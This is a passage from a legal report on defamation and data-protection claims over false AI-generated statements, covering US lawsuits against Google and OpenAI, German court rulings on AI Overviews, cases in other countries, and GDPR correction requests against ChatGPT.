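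The Georgia court classed Walters as a public figure. Starbuck and Google agree that Starbuck is one, at least for the purposes of the motion. According to Bot Mutiny, Keene is a limited public figure, someone prominent only in connection with a particular subject, and also has to prove actual malice. Wolf River appears to be a private plaintiff, which Volokh thinks makes its case considerably stronger.

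Both standards developed for human publishers. A court can ask what a newspaper's reporter and editor knew when they printed a false accusation, but when Google's AI generated an accusation against Starbuck, probably nobody at Google had read it or even knew that someone had asked about him. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* points out that a program also cannot form the intent that courts look for. To prove actual malice, a plaintiff must show that the particular people responsible for the publication had the required state of mind, and Adams found hardly any earlier decisions on how to apply that rule to AI.

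### Knowledge after notice

One way to establish a company's state of mind is to look at what its employees knew after someone complained. If they learn that a specific statement is false and can stop it, letting it continue looks like actual malice. In *Large Libel Models?* Volokh suggested that providers should have to block specific false statements once notified of them, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) recognises that employees' knowledge could help Starbuck.

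Starbuck says he started complaining in December 2023, when he discovered that Bard was linking him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and an employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 Google merged Bard into its newer product, Gemini, and Starbuck posted again. The employee then wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The first of the 22 outputs is from 14 August.

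The court did not have those letters, so Adams considered what they might have contained. They might have identified the same 22 claims and reached the people responsible for the AI's output, who might have been able to act but chosen not to. That possibility was enough for the case to continue. Google objected that a legal department is not an engineering team, but Adams would not assume that the legal department had no responsibility for the output.

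Starbuck will find this harder to prove than to allege, because the accusations kept changing. A letter sent by 12 August could have warned Google about the Capitol riot claim, which appears four times in the list. It is less likely to have mentioned a shooting that appears only once, on 17 October. Starbuck may have to argue that a company is reckless about the next false accusation if it knows its system keeps inventing crimes by one man. That argument has some force, because a provider can stop its system from answering questions about a particular person, as happened with ChatGPT and Turley. But it stretches the usual test, which concerns what the defendant knew about the statement the plaintiff is suing over.

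Keene's allegations fit the usual test better. He complained to Google three times in 2025, and he says it apologised. One overview from that period stated that he was serving a life sentence without parole in Butner, North Carolina. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to his amended complaint, an overview made the same claim on 15 June 2026, about a year later. If he can prove that his complaints to Google covered this claim and reached people who could correct it, he won't need to argue about what new false claims Google should have expected its system to generate.

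The notice approach gives a third party no remedy for harm that occurs before the first complaint. Its value also depends on how a provider handles notices, which this report discusses along with other ways of reducing harm.

### Negligent design

A private plaintiff can argue instead that the company designed its system carelessly, without showing that anyone knew about a particular falsehood. Volokh borrows this idea from the law on defective products, under which a manufacturer may be liable if a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury at an acceptable cost. For example, a system could check that a quotation exists before displaying it, which would probably have stopped the invented Washington Post quotation about Turley.

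Wolf River could propose an even simpler design, in which a program checks whether a page cited for a lawsuit against a company names that company. This check would have flagged two of the four sources for the first overview. The other two would have needed a closer comparison, because a page can name a company without supporting the claim about it.

Walters made a cruder version of the argument, that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all when it knew the system would hallucinate. The court rejected this because it would make a developer liable for every error no matter how careful it had been, which is strict liability rather than negligence. Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, which he needed to prove negligence. He also did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who described the company's efforts to prevent such errors as "industry-leading".

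Tests show that some leading models guess far less often than others when they lack an answer. A better-prepared plaintiff could present these more cautious models as proof that a safer design exists. The provider would reply that a model which abstains more also withholds correct answers, as Obeso and colleagues found. A jury would then have to weigh the value of those answers against the harm to people like Wolf River's owners. That comparison is difficult, but product cases often require similar ones.

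Goldman sees problems with relying on industry practice. The largest company more or less sets the standard and so will probably meet it, while smaller firms may not be able to afford the same measures. Arguments about which practices count as standard also make lawsuits longer and more expensive.

Evidence about how a system was designed is less useful to public figures. The Georgia court treated OpenAI's efforts to reduce hallucinations and warn users as evidence that it had not acted with actual malice. Goldman reads the decision as implying that such efforts always rule out actual malice. That rule would go too far if it protected a company that had spent heavily on accuracy in general but ignored repeated complaints about false answers concerning one person. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer about him would probably be false.

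### The chatbot's "admissions"

Starbuck's third kind of evidence is the AI's own output. He says its responses to prompts included an admission of a "deliberate, engineered bias" intended to damage people with whom Google's executives disagree politically. Such a policy, if real, would go well beyond recklessness. Google argued that manipulative prompts produced the output. Adams acknowledged that the theory might be "sensational" but would not disregard it before discovery, because the AI might have been able to examine its own programming and might have accurately reported what it found.

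Volokh calls these supposed admissions "red herrings" in The Volokh Conspiracy and doubts that a company's AI can make admissions on its behalf. The technical case against them is also strong. An employee's confession is useful evidence because the employee may have witnessed the company's decision. A language model has no such memory of why its engineers built it as they did, and repeatedly asking whether it is biased can make a confession a likely continuation of the conversation. By Starbuck's own account, the same system had also generated a fictitious ex-wife for him. A denial from the chatbot would be equally worthless as evidence for Google.

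Better evidence of deliberate bias would be internal documents, the instructions that Google gave the model, or a test of how often the model falsely accused comparable people with different politics. Discovery could provide the documents and instructions, and an expert could run the test.

Adams also noted Starbuck's allegation that the AI had invented sources, because courts have treated fabrication as a sign of actual malice. That inference works for reporters, who know when they have invented a source. But a model can generate a false citation without anyone knowing it is false.

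### Harm

Walters conceded in his deposition that he had suffered no actual damage. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, as Georgia law requires. Courts sometimes presume that a statement caused harm, but because the accusation concerned a matter of public interest, he would also have had to prove actual malice to benefit from that presumption.

Some states presume harm from especially serious accusations, a rule called defamation per se. Delaware has this rule, but Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, does not. Google argued that Tennessee law applied and that Starbuck had not described any specific damage to his reputation. The claim survived under either state's law because Adams found that emotional distress was enough even in Tennessee. Starbuck had described his fear that someone would attack him or his family over the false accusations,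 and said he had already received death threats.

Wolf River alleges the most concrete losses. One customer cancelled a $39,680 contract in March 2025 after finding the supposed lawsuits on Google. Another cancelled a $150,000 contract even though the chief executive had told that customer the claims were false. A non-profit organisation ended a $147,400 solar project and a $26,644 lighting project, and someone else turned down a $26,400 proposal. The alleged losses total about $390,000.

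The company is asking for far more. In a letter of March 2025, it put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million, and by June its estimate had risen to between $110 million and $210 million. Customers who named Google as their reason for cancelling are good evidence of what caused those cancellations. To support the larger figures, Wolf River will need evidence about people who never contacted it, and will have to separate the effect of the overviews from other causes, such as changes in demand or genuine bad reviews. Even so, a private company that can produce named customers and cancelled contracts has most of what Walters lacked.

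### Section 230 and generated text

A provider might avoid all of these questions if it had immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. The law, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". If someone posts a false accusation on Facebook, the victim can sue the person who wrote it but generally not Meta. The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even "in part", for creating or developing the information, and much of the dispute about AI is about whether that definition includes a company whose model writes the false statement.

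The usual view is that Section 230 does not protect text that a chatbot generates. Reason argues that the chatbot is the speaker, and Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, agrees. Volokh and the law professor Jane Bambauer also conclude that the section does not apply, in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* Baughman (2026), who is Starbuck's lawyer, makes the same case in *Defamation by chatbot*. According to GZERO Media, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that AI can generate content that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and so falls outside the protection, but his remark was not a ruling.

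The argument for immunity is that a model only rearranges what other people wrote. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that courts have tended to extend Section 230 as far as they can, and that some have protected algorithms that treat all content alike. In the leading cases, though, those algorithms recommended other people's posts rather than writing new ones.

The argument for immunity should be stronger when someone else supplied the falsehood. Google would have a reasonable case when its AI Overview repeated the April Fools' story about Cwmbran's roundabouts, because another website had made the false claim. Its case would be poor for the claim that Minnesota's attorney general had sued Wolf River, if none of the cited pages contained it. Conflation is closer to fabrication than to repetition here, because other people supplied the separate facts but only the model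 combined them into an accusation.

Courts have so far decided only related questions. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's guide for online platforms, describes several. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal court in California held that a platform kept its immunity when it used AI to moderate users' posts. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), the same court held that Meta might lose its immunity if its AI tools had contributed enough to the content of advertisements, but left for later how much they had contributed. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court went further and denied immunity for the algorithm that recommended a dangerous video to a child.

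None of these decisions concerned defamation by a chatbot or a search summary. *Bouck* may help future plaintiffs get past a motion to dismiss, but Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) stresses that the judge made no findings of fact and that other courts don't have to follow the decision. According to Munger, Tolles & Olson's summary of an article by Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen (2026), judges are also increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI at that stage. In August 2026, Crowell & Moring still described Section 230's application to generated output as an issue courts had yet to decide.

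The main defamation cases have not settled whether Section 230 protects companies from liability for their models' false answers. Google sought dismissal of Starbuck's suit by arguing about publication, actual malice and damages, not Section 230. Walters also lost on grounds other than Section 230. In Germany, where Section 230 does not apply, a Munich court has held Google directly responsible for false claims in its AI Overviews, according to UTS (2026).

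Congress could answer the question by statute but has not done so. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to make clear that AI companies have no immunity for what their systems generate, and Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. The James Madison Institute, a policy organisation in Florida, proposes a compromise under which a provider would lose its immunity only if the claimant identified the exact prompt and output, explained why the statement was false and showed actual harm, and the provider failed to act within a reasonable time.

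That proposal would protect providers that respond to complaints, but it would leave Wolf River without compensation for contracts it lost before it complained. It would also be hard to apply when the answer's wording changes each time someone asks. In October 2026 a House Democrat circulated a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

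## Claims against AI providers in Germany and other countries

None of the American plaintiffs has yet won a judgment against an AI company. In Germany, two publishers obtained a court order against Google just over four months after its AI Overviews linked them to a scam. The error resembled the one in Wolf River Electric's case, but the publishers did not have to prove that anyone at Google was at fault, that a customer had read the overviews, or that they had lost money.

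### The Munich case

One claimant is a Munich publishing house with 12 imprints that sells through an online shop called Verlagshaus24. The other is its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines about technology and history under the name GeraMond. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", a German word for a scam. The judgment of 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), reproduces two AI Overviews that appeared for this search.

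On 20 January the overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices, especially subscription traps. It listed two unrelated companies among the names under which the business supposedly operated. According to the overview, the firm kept billing customers who had already paid, failed to unlock digital content they had bought, and ignored their letters. The overview also advised readers, for example, to object to demands by registered post and find a specialised lawyer. The same search on 26 January produced a different text, which also began with "Yes" and described invoices for "Premium Gold packages" after phone calls that many customers could not remember.

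Both overviews cited a law firm's article warning about another business. The article mentioned neither publisher, so the overviews had conflated the publishers with someone else.

The publishers' lawyer wrote to Google on 2 February and emailed a copy. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and pointed to an online form, which the lawyer then used. On 10 February the search still brought up a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious business. Google attributed the change to a revision through machine learning.

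The court issued an interim injunction, a provisional order that applies until a full trial or a successful appeal. It bars Google from repeating eight statements about the parent company and seven about its subsidiary. The court can fine Google up to €250,000 for each violation, payable to the state, not the publishers. If Google does not pay, the court can order the detention of its managers. The judges refused to limit the order to Germany, because EU rules require other member states to recognise such judgments.

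### Why the court held Google directly responsible

The publishers relied on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which originally protected property. A landowner can use it to make a neighbour stop an interference without proving that the neighbour was careless, because its purpose is to end the interference, not to punish anyone. German courts apply the same rule to reputation, including a company's business standing. LG München I states expressly that fault is irrelevant to such a claim. The publishers did not seek damages, which would have required them to prove intent or negligence.

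The publishers still had to show that Google was the right defendant. German law distinguishes between someone who causes an interference directly and someone who only contributes to it. An ordinary search engine is usually treated as a contributor. Under a 2018 decision of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, it has to act only after someone notifies it of a violation that is obvious at first glance. Google argued that the same rule covered AI Overviews and that the publishers' complaints had not revealed an obvious violation.

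The court first distinguished the overviews from a list of links, where the statements come from the linked sites. The overviews answered the question with "Yes", arranged the material under their own headings and recommended what to do. The court attributed this text to Google because Google had introduced the AI and was the only party with influence over its algorithms.

More important to the court, the overviews made claims that appeared in none of the search results. No linked page connected the publishers with the other companies or accused them of often changing their names.

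The court then found that the reasons for treating search engines leniently did not apply to AI Overviews. A search engine has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists and cannot investigate whether they are telling the truth, but Google could compare an overview with its source pages, at least by automated means. The Federal Court of Justice had also wanted to protect search engines because people need them to use the web. AI Overviews are not necessary for this, since the links already make the mass of information manageable. Google argued at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence.

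Finally, under the lenient rule, nobody would have been answerable for a false statement that took some checking to disprove. Google would have had to act only on obvious violations, and the publishers could not sue the linked websites over a claim that those sites had never made.

These arguments differ in scope. The gap exists only when the overview adds something of its own, because a person harmed by an accurate summary of a false article can still sue whoever wrote the article. The argument about form would cover nearly every AI Overview, including the one that repeated the April Fools' story about Cwmbran's roundabouts. The court did not have to decide such a case. But when Google cited customer reviews as the basis for some of the claims, the court leaned towards the broader view and held that Google had adopted those claims by rewording them.

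The judgment also leaves unclear whether Google must act before anyone complains. A direct wrongdoer normally has to stop whether or not there has been a complaint, but the judges added that it might be worth considering a duty to check only after one. They left the point open because the publishers had complained twice. They rejected any limit to obvious violations and said that, once notified, Google should have compared the overview with its sources. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a commentary by a German law firm, suggests that this requirement could matter more to search companies in practice than the question of whose statement an overview is. Someone would have to read each complaint properly, and replying that the email went to the wrong address would not be enough.

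### Links that users could have checked

Google argued that the links showed users where the information came from, and that users know they should not trust AI-generated text blindly. The court accepted that people could check the links but rejected the argument, because a speaker remains responsible for a false statement even if the audience could find out that it is false.

German courts already apply this principle to newspaper front pages. Many people read only the headline, so a headline that makes sense by itself can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it. An AI Overview also makes sense by itself. The court found no indication in these overviews that they might be unreliable, although a three-dot symbol beside them opened a box with information about the source. The court also saw a tension in Google's position, because an overview would save users little work if they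 had to open every link to verify it.

### The hosting exemption

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online intermediaries, limits the liability of companies that only transmit or store other people's information. Under Article 6, a hosting service is not liable for illegal material stored by a user unless it knows about the material and fails to remove it promptly. A social network can rely on this when a user posts a false accusation.

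Google could not rely on the liability exemption, because the court regarded the overviews as Google's own statements rather than information it stored for someone else. The same finding ruled out the notice-and-takedown protection that Google claimed as a search engine. The exemption would not have decided the case anyway, because Article 6(4) lets national courts order a service to stop or prevent a violation even when it is exempt from liability. The publishers wanted only an injunction, so the more important issue was whether Google was a direct or an indirect wrongdoer under German law. The exemption would matter more in a claim for damages.

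The publishers could not rely on two other EU laws. Data protection law covers living people, not companies, and the court interpreted the AI Act as allowing at most a complaint to a regulator.

### Opinions and the burden of proof

The court considered some of the banned statements to be opinions, including the claim that the shop was known for dubious practices. German law protects even harsh and unreasonable opinions. According to an English translation of the judgment (Munich Regional Court I, 2026), Google lost on these as well because they depended on a nonexistent connection with other companies. The publishers had supplied a sworn statement that there was no such connection. The court also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual, because an algorithm had produced the text and it did not express anybody's conviction.

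In this part of the ruling, the judges accepted that Google could in principle rely on freedom of expression, then weighed it against the publishers' reputation. Security Management therefore goes too far in reporting that the ruling means AI-generated statements have no free speech protection. An AI-generated opinion based on true facts might well be protected if weighed in the same way.

Google had to prove seriously damaging factual claims, such as that the firm ignored written enquiries. It submitted negative reviews from several websites, some about subscriptions that customers had paid for but not received. The court held that reviews by unknown people could not prove the claims. This rule is hard for a product that summarises the web to meet, because reviews may be the only public evidence of how a small firm treats its customers. An overview that attributed the complaints to reviewers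 would have been easier to defend than one that presented them as facts.

The publishers failed on two points. The court refused to stop Google from linking them to a debt collection agency. It did not think the claim damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had offered no evidence that it was false. The court also refused to ban the statement that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way, because it found no such statement in either overview. This is puzzling, because the January 20 text ends with a warning about a "known scheme" that works this way. The judges may have read that sentence as describing the scheme rather than the publishers.

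### Google's appeal and the criticism

The ruling became widely known on 12 June, when the broadcaster DW published *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026). Google announced an appeal. A spokesperson said that the overwhelming majority of AI Overviews are accurate and that the company designs them "to reflect the information that exists on the web", according to Security Management. That statement is a weak defence to this claim because none of the linked pages connected the publishers to the other companies.

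Munich's higher regional court appears not to have decided the appeal by early December 2026. German procedure does not allow a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice over an interim injunction, so the dispute can reach that court only after a full trial.

The firm Grünecker questions whether information should count as the provider's own statement just because an AI system combined it in fluent sentences. It points out that search engines have always selected and arranged material automatically, and adds that broad liability could lead them to suppress too much. It also cites the EU's new code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, which does not treat everything a model generates as written by the provider. The code is a poor guide to this question because it is not binding and concerns transparency and risk management, not claims by people harmed by an answer.

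The worry about suppression is more serious than the objection about automation. A provider that cannot prove customers' claims about a business may choose to display nothing about it, including warnings about real fraud. The objection about automation fails to account for the difference between ranking pages and making claims, since ranking a page first does not accuse anyone. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) sides with the court, comparing the rewriting in an overview to a newspaper's editorial discretion.

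### Other German rulings

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a very different view of AI summaries. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company sought to stop a Dublin-based search company, evidently Google, from naming its brands when users asked for "Duftzwillinge", cheaper scents that imitate well-known ones. The AI Overviews and the chatbot-style AI Mode had listed sellers of imitations and linked to their websites. The perfume company claimed trade mark infringement and unfair competition.

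The trade mark claim against the search company failed. A defendant infringes a trade mark only by actively using it, with control over that use, in its own commercial communication. The Berlin court found that the company does not steer the content of the summaries and only creates the technical conditions for presenting what other people have written.

The rulings differ partly because the law and the facts differed. The Berlin court had to decide whose advertising the text was, not whether an accusation was true, and other websites did compare the imitations with the branded perfumes. The perfume company had also made clear that it was not complaining about any failure to act after notice. Still, the Berlin court found that Google does not steer what its summaries contain, while the Munich court held Google responsible because nobody else can influence the algorithms. Both are partly right,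 since nobody at Google chooses the individual sentences, but the company designs the system and decides whether to display its output. For false accusations, the Munich approach seems better because a victim needs a remedy from someone who can prevent a repetition.

Before the publishers won their injunction, a Hamburg court had issued one on 23 September 2025 against xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok. heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports that Grok had falsely claimed that taxpayers finance Campact, a German campaigning association. The abstract published with LG Hamburg (2025) is AI-generated, so it may not give the court's exact reasoning. According to the abstract, xAI was liable because it had adopted the statement by presenting it on its own account on the social network X, and it made no difference that an AI had written it. Text posted on a company's public account looks more like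 the company's own statement than a reply in a private chat does. Forrester wrote in October 2026 that two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech, which fits the Munich and Hamburg rulings.

In February 2024, before either case, a court in Kiel held the operator of a business information website responsible after the site's software wrongly reported that a company was to be struck off the register for lack of assets. The software processed official notices automatically and was not a chatbot. The court treated the false entry as the operator's own statement because the operator had chosen to publish without human review.

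In a Frankfurt case of September 2025, a group of doctors used competition law to challenge an AI Overview about penis enlargement. They said it wrongly described the operation as severing a hidden part of the penis and moving it outwards, and argued that the summary drew visitors away from their websites. Their application failed, but the court accepted that false information in an overview could justify an injunction in another case, according to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*.

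On 12 May 2026, the higher regional court in Hamm decided a case against a deployer, a cosmetic surgery clinic whose chatbot had falsely told users that the clinic's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) reports that the court ordered the clinic to stop. According to the judgment as published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organisation, the clinic's website had at some point advertised specialist titles for other doctors but never for the directors. The chatbot may therefore have attributed a colleague's qualification to them, although the website is only one possible source of the error.

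Vetrugno argues in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the rulings from Munich, Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm converge on the principle that a company that places a generative system between itself and the public is responsible for what the system generates. The rulings do show a pattern, but a looser one. The Frankfurt claim failed, the Hamm case concerned a business's statements about its own staff, and the list leaves out Berlin. The law firm SKW Schwarz describes the underlying test more cautiously, saying that liability depends on whether people understand the output as the provider's own statement.

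The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which could then consider a chatbot's false answer for the first time. Its decision would apply more clearly to a clinic than to a search company, because unfair competition law covers how a business advertises itself, which is different from a provider's responsibility to a stranger accused in its model's output.

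### Canada, Australia, Ireland and China

Elsewhere, well-known claims have ended without a ruling. Ashley MacIsaac withdrew his Canadian lawsuit against Google, and Brian Hood never sued OpenAI in Australia.

In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot promised a discount that the airline later refused to give. As Schneier on Security recounts, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for itself, but the tribunal rejected that argument. The passenger had relied on the answer and suffered a direct loss, so the case gives little guidance on harm to someone's reputation.

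In Ireland, the broadcaster Dave Fanning sued Microsoft after its MSN news site displayed his photograph with a story about another broadcaster's trial for alleged sexual misconduct. The story came from BNN Breaking, a website that used AI to produce articles, and Fanning sued that site too. His claim concerns an automated news feed rather than an answer to a user's question. No British or Irish court appears to have decided whether a provider is liable in defamation for a chatbot's answer.

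In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a user's claim for compensation from a chatbot provider. The user had asked the chatbot about a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When the user objected, the chatbot promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if the information was wrong. The court held that an AI system cannot make a binding promise on its provider's behalf and that the provider would be liable only if it had been at fault. It found that the provider had taken reasonable steps to warn users and improve accuracy. The decision does not directly contradict the Munich ruling, because the publishers in that case were third parties seeking only an injunction to stop a falsehood, which required no finding of fault.

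### The Munich facts under American law

An American court would probably agree with the Munich judges that the supposed link to two other companies was a false statement of fact and plainly concerned the publishers. Google's argument about the links would probably fare no better than it did in James Keene's case, because a search for a shop's name and the word "scam" is also a request for facts.

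In Munich, the publishers relied on emails with the overviews attached and a printout of a results page, which persuaded the court that Google had displayed the text. To find publication, an American court would also want proof that an outsider had read the text, such as a customer's screenshot.

In the United States, the publishers would also generally have to prove that the accusations were false, at least if a court regarded possible consumer fraud as a matter of public interest. The supposed link to the other companies should be easy to disprove. The claims about unanswered letters and repeated demands for payment would be harder, because Google could point to real complaints. The publishers won on those claims in Munich because Google could not prove them true, but in a US court the same uncertainty could help Google.

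The publishers would next have to prove fault. They are private firms and the cited article did not name them, so they could probably argue negligence, as Wolf River could. If a court treated them as public figures, they would have to prove actual malice, and the dates would be important. The two overviews in the injunction appeared in January, before anyone had complained. Only the similar text of 10 February appeared after notice, eight days after the lawyer's letter.

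Under Section 230, Google would have a weak claim to immunity for linking the companies, because no other website had made that link. It could argue more plausibly for immunity over the complaints about customer service, because they came from reviewers. The Munich court did not count this in Google's favor, since Google had reworded what the reviewers wrote.

German and American law differ most in their remedies. American courts rarely ban a statement before trial, because they regard such bans as a threat to free speech. Wolf River Electric has waited since March 2025 for a ruling on whether Google defamed it. To win damages in an American court, the publishers would usually also need evidence of harm. But a successful American claim could be worth millions of dollars, while the Munich order brought the publishers no compensation.

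## Getting false personal data corrected or erased

The Munich publishers could not use data protection law, because it protects living people, not companies. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can demand that a company correct or erase false information about them, without having to sue for defamation. The GDPR also applies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Requests are normally free. If the company refuses, the person can complain to a public authority, which can investigate and issue orders. These rights apply even if the false statement isn't damaging and nobody else has read it.

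The route has worked badly in practice. As of early December 2026, no European authority appears to have published a decision ordering a provider to correct a chatbot's false answer about a particular person.

### What the GDPR requires of a provider

The GDPR puts its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. For a public chatbot, that is normally the provider. Four provisions matter most:

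| Provision | Requirement | Applied to a wrong birth date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(d), accuracy | Take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay | Deal with the error even without a formal request |
| Article 15, access | Give people a copy of their data and any available information about its source | Disclose which dates the provider holds and where they came from |
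| Article 16, rectification | Correct inaccurate data without undue delay | Make the chatbot give the right date |
| Article 17, erasure | Delete data on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing | Delete the wrong date, so that the chatbot gives none |

Accuracy under Article 5 depends partly on the purpose for which a company uses the data, and OpenAI has relied on this. It told the Italian data protection authority (the Garante) that nobody should treat ChatGPT as an accurate source of information and that no language model can be 100% accurate. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* sets out both this defence and the findings of a European task force on ChatGPT. The task force accepted that OpenAI's purpose was to train a model and not necessarily to supply accurate information, but it thought users would probably take the answers as accurate. It concluded that warnings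 about errors were useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can't be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*. OpenAI's argument is weaker now that ChatGPT searches the web when someone asks who a person is, because the obvious purpose of such a search is to inform.

Some lawyers first ask whether an invented statement is personal data at all. Jansen and Per Meyerdierks argue in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026) that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. The GDPR would then cover a false conviction in a biography but not a short story about a named person's adventures on Mars. Falsity alone can't exclude a statement, since the right to correct inaccurate personal data would then have nothing to apply to.

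### Two complaints against OpenAI

The Vienna-based campaign group noyb has brought the two best-known complaints. The first, from April 2024, concerned a public figure whose birth date ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. Max Schrems, the privacy activist who founded noyb, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant.

Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), the company replied that correction was impossible. It could block data from appearing in answers to prompts that contained his name, but only by blocking everything about him. He had also asked what data OpenAI held about him, but the company gave him no information about the data, its sources or its recipients. noyb asked the Austrian authority to investigate, enforce the access request and impose a fine.

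The second complaint, noyb (2025), concerns a much worse falsehood about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never been accused of a crime. He asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?", and the complaint reproduces the answer. It described him as the father of two boys, aged 7 and 10, who were found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It falsely said he had murdered them, tried to kill a third son and received a 21-year sentence. Holmen is from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap between the boys in the story was close to the gap between two of his sons. These details make it hard to argue that the answer was about another man of the same name.

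Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a standard reply. In March 2025 noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its model, to restrict the use of his data during the investigation, and to consider a fine. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that it had since added online search to the version of ChatGPT in the complaint, and that this had improved its accuracy.

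noyb tried to keep the case in Norway. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads on cases that cross borders, which for OpenAI means Ireland's Data Protection Commission. noyb argued that the American company controls the model and that the Dublin office mostly does sales, pointing out that a LinkedIn search showed only 22 employees there. The argument seems to have failed, since Jansen reports that the Irish authority now has the complaint. Neither complaint appears to have led to a published decision.

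### The Italian fine and the Irish authority

Italy was the first country to act. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, partly because ChatGPT's answers did not always match the facts. It suspended that order in April on nine conditions. One required OpenAI to give people in Italy, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a tool for having false data about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI set up a form for objections and erasure but told the Garante that it was still researching how to correct false data. People who wanted a correction could use the same form or send an email.

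In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for failing to report a data breach, identify a legal basis for training, inform people properly, check users' ages and run an information campaign as ordered. The fine did not cover false answers. The Garante treated inaccuracy as a separate breach that was still going on when the Irish authority became the lead authority on 15 February 2024, and sent that part of the case to Ireland.

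A court in Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the Garante lost the power to decide once OpenAI had a recognised establishment in Ireland, because a pending case moves to the lead authority if a company gains such an establishment at any time before the final decision. The Garante had argued that it could keep jurisdiction over breaches that had ended before February 2024, but the court found no legal basis for that distinction. The court did not consider OpenAI's other objections, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. When the ruling came out, the Garante had not decided whether to appeal.

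*Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) criticises the result, arguing that Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an office there, in which case nobody can punish it. This gap should not affect the accuracy complaint, because the Garante regarded that breach as continuing. But the judgment makes it harder for another national authority to decide a similar complaint itself. The GDPR has an exception for cases that substantially affect people in only one country, which seems to suit a false answer about one private individual. The Rome court found that this exception did not apply to the Garante's much wider case, and the exception has evidently not kept Holmen's complaint in Norway.

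The annulled fine was the only final European decision about ChatGPT's launch period, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Poland had opened an investigation in 2023 after the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained about an invented biography, and France had received at least five complaints about ChatGPT. The Forum also points out that regulatory pressure has changed products even without a fine. Within weeks of the Italian order, OpenAI published a privacy notice and let people opt out of training. Such changes help future users more than they help someone who wants a specific falsehood removed.

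Much now depends on Ireland's data protection authority, which is short of time. Irish Legal News reports in *Data protection complaints surge by 45 per cent* (2026) that the authority received 16,160 new cases in 2025, up 45%, and concluded 11,734. Its work on AI has concentrated on how companies collect and use data. *DPC Annual Report 2025*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, mentions a review of OpenAI's risk assessment before the launch of ChatGPT Agent and a formal inquiry into the training of Grok, which covers lawfulness, purpose and transparency. In Canada, an investigation by privacy commissioners has led to a more direct commitment from OpenAI, which, according to Dataconomy, intends to clarify within six months how users can contest the accuracy of ChatGPT's information.

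### Making a request

Anyone who finds a false answer about themselves should first save it with the question, the date and a link to the conversation, and note the product, the model's name if it is shown, and whether search was on. Holmen's question is a good example to follow because it didn't suggest a crime. A question such as "Why did he go to prison?" already implies one, so the provider can blame the user's wording for the false details in the answer. Users should also turn off the setting that allows training on their chats, because ChatGPT conversations, including the false answer, can become training material by default.

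The next step is to repeat the question in new conversations, with search on and off, and keep every result. It's best to use an account that holds no information about the person, since some chatbots draw on earlier chats. The share of answers containing the error shows how persistent it is and gives a baseline for judging any later fix. If an accusation appears in 20% of answers and the provider changes nothing, five new answers will still all be clean about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 33%). It takes 14 clean answers in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

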